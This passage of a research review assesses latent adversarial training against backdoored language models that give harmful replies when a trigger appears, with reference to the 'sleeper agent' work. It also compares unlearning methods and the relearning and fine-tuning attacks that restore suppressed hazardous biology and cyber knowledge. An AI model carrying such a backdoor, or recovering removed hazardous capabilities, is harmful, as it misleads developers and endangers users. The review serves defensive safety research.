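A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. Developers who don't know the trigger can't train against it directly. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models in which other researchers had planted triggers for harmful replies. They assumed that a developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like but doesn't know the trigger. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. A separate reward model scored the results, giving safer replies higher scores.

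With the trigger present, the original models scored −9.3 on average. DPO alone raised this only to about −6.3 and slightly worsened the score for one of the five backdoors. DPO with LAT raised the average to about +1.9 and improved the scores for all five. Without the trigger, DPO with LAT averaged 3.9, compared with 4.0 for DPO alone, and MMLU fell by less than one percentage point. In a variant that gave the training approximate triggers, MMLU fell by 2.3 points for one model.

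This is the paper's clearest success for LAT, since the same training without LAT mostly failed. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, named after a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others built a model whose backdoor survived safety training. That seems premature, because they didn't test Hubinger's models and they knew what kind of behaviour they were looking for, which a developer facing a real sleeper agent might not. The triggers also kept some of their effect, as the gap between 1.9 and 3.9 shows.

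### Unlearning and relearning

Guo led the experiment on Harry Potter and shared the lead with Cindy Wu on the experiment on dangerous knowledge. For Harry Potter, the team modified Eldan and Russinovich's method to also train the model away from the original books, then added LAT. Adding LAT lowered Familiarity on the basic test from 4.2% to 2.7%, compared with 53.3% for the untouched Llama 2 model. When the prompt included a summary of the series, Familiarity fell from 11.6% to 3.9%, though the unmodified method had already reached 7.1%. MMLU dropped from 45.6% to 43.9%.

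Oddly, all of these tests use Familiarity, although *Eight Methods* had argued months earlier that the measure can mislead. The team repeated the tests with Spanish, a jailbreak and hints in the prompt, but left out the trivia questions and the probes, which had revealed the most. The results show that LAT makes the model less likely to write about Harry Potter, but not whether it removes any of the model's knowledge of the subject.

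The second experiment is more informative. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, here in biology and cybersecurity. Its creators, Li and others, also proposed an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which makes the model's activations useless on hazardous text and leaves them alone elsewhere. It minimises

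‖M(t) − c·u‖² averaged over hazardous text + α · ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² averaged over ordinary text

where M(t) is the activations of one layer at token t, M₀(t) is what they were before unlearning, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. LAT adds a disturbance to the activations in the first term, chosen to help the model predict the hazardous text. The researchers also tried LAT with gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of that text.

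To test relearning, they trained Zephyr 7B on the same two examples from the hazardous text up to 20 times and recorded its best score. Guessing would score 25%.

| | MMLU | Biology | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 62.5% | – | 43.2% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 48.0% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 30.1% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent + LAT | 56.6% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 29.6% | 40.0% |
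| RMU | 59.2% | 31.9% | 50.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| RMU + LAT | 58.0% | 25.0% | 43.0% | 24.4% | 31.0% |

Two examples can't contain the answers to a whole exam, so the recovered scores are good evidence that all four methods mostly suppress knowledge. The final scores are lower with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning, because retraining closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model with LAT and 74.7% without it. But models with LAT start from lower scores, so their gap is wider, and they regained about as many percentage points on average (15.9) as the others (15.7). LAT seems to have lowered the scores further without making them much harder to raise again. The biology scores after relearning also varied a good deal across the three runs of each method.

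Other researchers have found RMU on its own to be fragile. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that retraining on harmless data undoes the unlearning. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and others restored most of the hazardous abilities with as few as 10 unrelated examples. By changing only the activations, they also brought the biology score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The weights were still those of the unlearned model, so the knowledge must have remained in them and RMU had only suppressed it.

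*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) partly contradicts this. In its tests, RMU held up fairly well against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, with recovery scores of 0.32 to 0.36, and did badly only when the fine-tuning data came from the forgotten subject (0.79). A rival method, negative preference optimization, was weaker on unrelated tasks (0.53 to 0.70) and slightly better on the forgotten subject (0.69). It is still easy to undo. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), 60 examples raised the biology accuracy of a Zephyr model unlearned this way to 63%, about the same as the original Zephyr.

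Other researchers have since tested RMU with LAT. For example, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares it with methods designed to withstand fine-tuning.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 that LAT is hard to set up and that its results depend on the data, the layers and the size of the disturbance. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They had hoped that LAT would remove the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. They say their results support this idea but do not confirm it, and they did not examine which components had changed.

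## Choosing which components to edit when removing facts

*Mechanistic Unlearning* chooses which components to edit before training, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues left open which components their training had changed. Guo and colleagues first identify the parts of a model that supply a fact, then train only those parts and freeze the rest. In a summary for lay readers, they explain that they wanted to find where unwanted knowledge is stored so that they could remove it fully from the weights. The paper represents Guo's line of research most fully, because it uses probes and patching to guide the edit and tests like those in *Eight Methods* to check whether the fact stays removed.

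### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

When a language model completes the prompt "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of", a few MLP layers first add "basketball" to the activations at the athlete's name. Guo and colleagues, following Nanda, Geva and others, call this stage "lookup". In the later extraction stage, attention heads and other MLP layers turn this information into the next word.

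If unlearning damages only the extraction stage, the model can no longer finish the sentence, but "basketball" is still present in its activations. Other components might use it to answer a multiple-choice question, and a little retraining might repair the damaged ones. Guo and colleagues therefore expected an edit to the lookup stage to be more robust, because the information would never enter the activations.

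### Two ways of locating a fact

A localization method gives each component c an importance score S(c) and selects the components for which |S(c)| exceeds a threshold τ. Guo and colleagues set τ so that the main methods they compared could change the same number of parameters.

Causal tracing, from Meng and others, uses activation patching to score each component by its effect on the model's output. Attribution patching estimates these effects with a faster linear approximation. Guo and colleagues call both methods "output tracing" and expected them to favour extraction components, since many facts share these while the lookup is more spread out. In Gemma-7B, both methods picked mostly later MLP layers, as expected. In Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing also picked some of the early lookup layers.

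To find the lookup stage for sports, the team trained probes on each layer to predict the athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. Some attention heads also affected the information about sport, but the team left them out because they might have other functions.

Probes don't work for CounterFact, a dataset of varied facts that Meng and others built, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. The team instead used path patching, which disturbs a single connection between two components. They first looked for components that directly change the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and treated these as the extraction stage. Then they disturbed the connections from each MLP layer to those components and selected the layers with the largest effect. This procedure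 also measures effects on the output, although only through the extraction stage, so it differs less from output tracing than the method used for sports does.

### The training loss

To replace a fact with a false one, the researchers minimise

L = λ₁ · L_injection + λ₂ · L_retain + λ₃ · L_SFT

L_injection is small when the model gives the new answer, such as golf for LeBron James, a high probability. L_retain is small when the model gives high probability to the correct answers for other facts in the dataset. L_SFT is the ordinary next-token loss on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and protects the model's other abilities. The researchers tuned λ₁ and left the other two weights at 1.

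To remove a fact without replacing it, Guo and colleagues use a different first term, which can be written as −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct sport. This term is about 2.3 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, where it is already close to its minimum of zero. Gradient ascent instead minimises log p, which has no lower limit, so it can push the probability far below what a model that had never seen the fact would give. Guo and colleagues found that gradient ascent does more damage to the facts and abilities they wanted to keep.

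### Results on sports facts

The sports dataset covers 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. The table shows the results after the team made Gemma-7B unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so guessing would score 25%.

| Components trained | Forgotten athletes, training prompt | Other athletes | Forgotten athletes, multiple choice | MMLU |
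|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

Output tracing clearly fails here. After attribution patching, the model never completed the training prompt correctly but still chose the right sport in about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. The advantage of the lookup layers over all MLP layers is harder to judge, because a model that had only lost the knowledge would score about 25%, so a score of 11% suggests the model had also learned to avoid the answer "basketball".

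Editing randomly chosen components caused little unlearning, possibly because the training settings didn't suit them. For the editing experiments in the revised paper, the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for three of the localizations and reused those settings for the rest. All the localizations then did about equally well on the training prompt.

In those experiments, the team edited all three models to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport. Only the lookup edits carried over usefully to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40% at producing the new answer. The methods differed much less when the team changed every athlete in one sport to golf.

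For relearning, the team followed a method from Deeb and Roger, retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. According to the post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, accuracy there should stay low if the information is gone and the facts are independent. Accuracy rose to as much as 63% after causal tracing but only to about 20% after lookup editing. However, editing the whole model, all MLP layers or random components gave results close to those of lookup editing. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against output tracing than for choosing the lookup stage.

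Probing gave similar results. After edits guided by output tracing, probes still recovered the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy, and they were least accurate after lookup editing. This comparison is partly circular because the team had used probes to choose the lookup layers. In Gemma-2-9B, lookup editing again did about as well as training the whole model or all MLP layers.

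### Results on CounterFact

An October 2024 preprint by Guo and colleagues reports scores for changing 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B. Every method reduced the original answers to 0% on the training prompts. In the table, "neighbouring facts" are similar facts that should stay the same.

| Components trained | Original answer, multiple choice | Original answer, reworded prompt | Other facts | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
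|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 29.5% | 3.5% | 96.5% | 73.3% | 69.1% |
| Causal tracing | 48.1% | 3.2% | 97.3% | 73.6% | 69.2% |
| Attribution patching | 94.4% | 28.6% | 97.4% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| All MLP layers | 39.0% | 8.3% | 92.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Whole model | 41.1% | 10.4% | 92.0% | 74.6% | 68.2% |
| Random components | 65.1% | 15.9% | 97.9% | 75.7% | 69.0% |

Lookup editing did best on multiple choice, but causal tracing matched it on everything else. With only 16 facts, the gap between the lookup layers and all MLP layers amounts to one or two facts. The revised paper adds two models and edits of 64 facts, and lookup editing still did best on multiple choice. Editing the 64 facts in four batches of 16 made the changes slightly more robust.

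Relearning tests revealed little on CounterFact, because no method regained more than 7% accuracy. They were also uninformative when the team edited all the athletes in a sport, because every edited model recovered completely. A model that relearns the sport of half the basketball players can reasonably guess that the others play it too.

### Smaller edits and weaker unlearning

In the 2024 workshop version, Guo and colleagues emphasise a different trade-off, in which automated localization needed smaller edits to achieve unlearning but the unlearning was much less robust. They measured edit size by training a mask that sets individual weights to zero. In the preprint's basketball experiment, causal tracing and attribution patching stopped the model from answering the training prompt correctly with far fewer masked weights, but only the lookup masks also worked on multiple choice. In the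 revised paper, the researchers call lookup editing more parameter-efficient, which is true only of the number of weights needed for forgetting that carries over to other formats.

Guo and colleagues also use the masks to argue that output tracing mainly targets extraction, but the CounterFact figures support this only weakly. At about 6 million masked weights, the causal tracing mask covered 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers and 0.13% of those in the lookup layers. The attribution patching mask covered 0.14% and 0.12%, although it also covered 0.60% of the weights in the extraction heads.

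### Does locating a fact help to remove it?

In 2023, Peter Hase and others argued that localization is not useful for model editing, because knowing where a fact is located need not tell researchers where to edit it. Guo and colleagues agree about output tracing. Edits guided by it often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. A component may matter for the output because the answer passes through it, even if the fact comes from somewhere else. But they argue that the objection doesn't apply to every kind of localization.

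This distinction explains the failures of output tracing well. It is less clear how much better it is to target the lookup stage than to train all MLP layers, which also changes the source of the fact. Targeting the lookup stage may do less damage to the model's other abilities. In the preprint, after the team changed 16 athletes' sport to golf in Gemma-7B, the model scored 61.1% on MMLU with lookup editing and 57.4% with training of all MLP layers.

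Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) pose a harder challenge in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, because they made sure they knew where the knowledge was. They taught two models facts about invented authors while updating only a random tenth of the models' value vectors, the rows of weights that determine what an MLP layer adds to the activations. They then applied four unlearning methods, either to that tenth or to a different random tenth. The balance between forgetting and retention was almost the same in both cases. With negative preference optimization on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, unlearning scored 0.619 on the tenth that had been trained and 0.625 on the other tenth (higher is better). None of the differences was statistically significant.

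Lee and colleagues did not test Guo's method, and their preprint doesn't cite *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Their scores also don't cover relearning or multiple-choice questions, where lookup editing had its main advantage. Perhaps many regions of a model can suppress a fact, but only some edits keep it from coming back. Running a relearning attack on both of Lee and colleagues' regions would test this.

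### From athletes to hazardous knowledge

Guo and colleagues hope that their method will help remove harmful knowledge and private information, but they didn't test it on either. Private information seems easier to remove, because a person's address, like an athlete's sport, is an attribute that the model looks up from a name.

Hazardous biology involves many facts, and the lookup stage gets harder to isolate as the facts become more varied. In Gemma-2-9B, the lookup layers for sports facts were 2–8, but in the preprint those for only 16 CounterFact facts were 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17, or about 1.1 billion parameters. For a whole field of knowledge, they might include most of the MLP layers, and the method would hardly differ from the baseline that trains them all. Some dangerous abilities, such as working out why an experiment failed, may not depend on a lookup.

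Harmful and harmless knowledge also overlap. According to the progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, making a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also makes it unlearn that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The report predicts a similar effect when a model unlearns hazardous biology, with harmless biological concepts disappearing too. Choosing the right layers to edit doesn't solve this problem if both kinds of knowledge use the same layers.

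### Later methods and relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, avoid the problem of locating knowledge by partly or wholly replacing the old weights. They first trained a model to copy the outputs of another model that had never seen the unwanted data. It copied them almost perfectly but still relearned the unwanted material quickly. A randomly initialised model trained on the same outputs relearned about as slowly as the one it was copying. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the researchers use it after ordinary unlearning. To save computation, they can start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

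θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise and β sets its scale. A larger α destroys more of the old weights, which makes relearning slower but requires more training to repair the model. In small synthetic experiments, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. The results were weaker on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, where the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers suspect that they distilled on too little data.

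*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking (SGTM), a method for choosing where knowledge will go before the model learns it. The researchers reserve a few attention heads and MLP units for an unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject updates only the reserved parts. Some of the remaining text trains the model with those parts switched off, and the rest trains the model normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also tends to update mostly the reserved parts, so the labels don't have to be complete.

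They used SGTM to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on biology, compared with 50 steps after RMU. A model trained without articles on biology and related subjects also needed 350 steps. This is good evidence that localization can make removal last. SGTM deletes the whole reserved region, whereas Lee, Hwang and colleagues only fine-tuned theirs, which may explain the difference. However, developers have to choose which subject to remove before the main training begins, and general knowledge takes about 5–6% more computation to learn. The model also had only 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful WMDP score.

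RepSelect works on finished models and selects directions in the activations instead of components. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, found that the most prominent directions in hazardous biology text represent broad topics such as viruses, or just common words, and are prominent in harmless text too. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fine-tuning attack made 34% of its measured changes along the top 50 directions, and existing unlearning methods made 33–41% of theirs there. RepSelect reduces this to about 6% by weakening those directions before each update:

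a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λ_i) · ⟨a, v_i⟩ · v_i

The v_i are the most prominent directions, the λ_i measure their strength, and λ_min is the smallest λ_i. If a direction is ten times as strong as the weakest one in the sum, the update keeps a tenth of its component along that direction. The same filter applies to the gradients.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods, including RMU, on three models and five datasets. After relearning, RepSelect still reduced the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative. For hazardous biology in Llama 3.1 8B, the probability per token rose only from 0.017 to 0.033 during relearning. Harmful replies about animal abuse were harder to remove, and their probability rose from 0.128 to 0.178. The biology result matters most for Guo's approach, because RepSelect achieved it without first identifying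 how the model recalls the facts.

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, ACL 2026) uses model circuits to predict how hard each example will be to unlearn. Developers might use this score to identify which facts are likely to survive unlearning, though it doesn't remove any facts itself.

The distillation, SGTM and RepSelect papers don't compare their methods with lookup editing. All three cite *Eight Methods*, and Sondej and colleagues also adapted an idea from the latent adversarial training paper, using a temporary adapter to bring out harmful behaviour before removing it. The distillation and RepSelect papers don't cite *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and the main text of the SGTM paper doesn't mention it.
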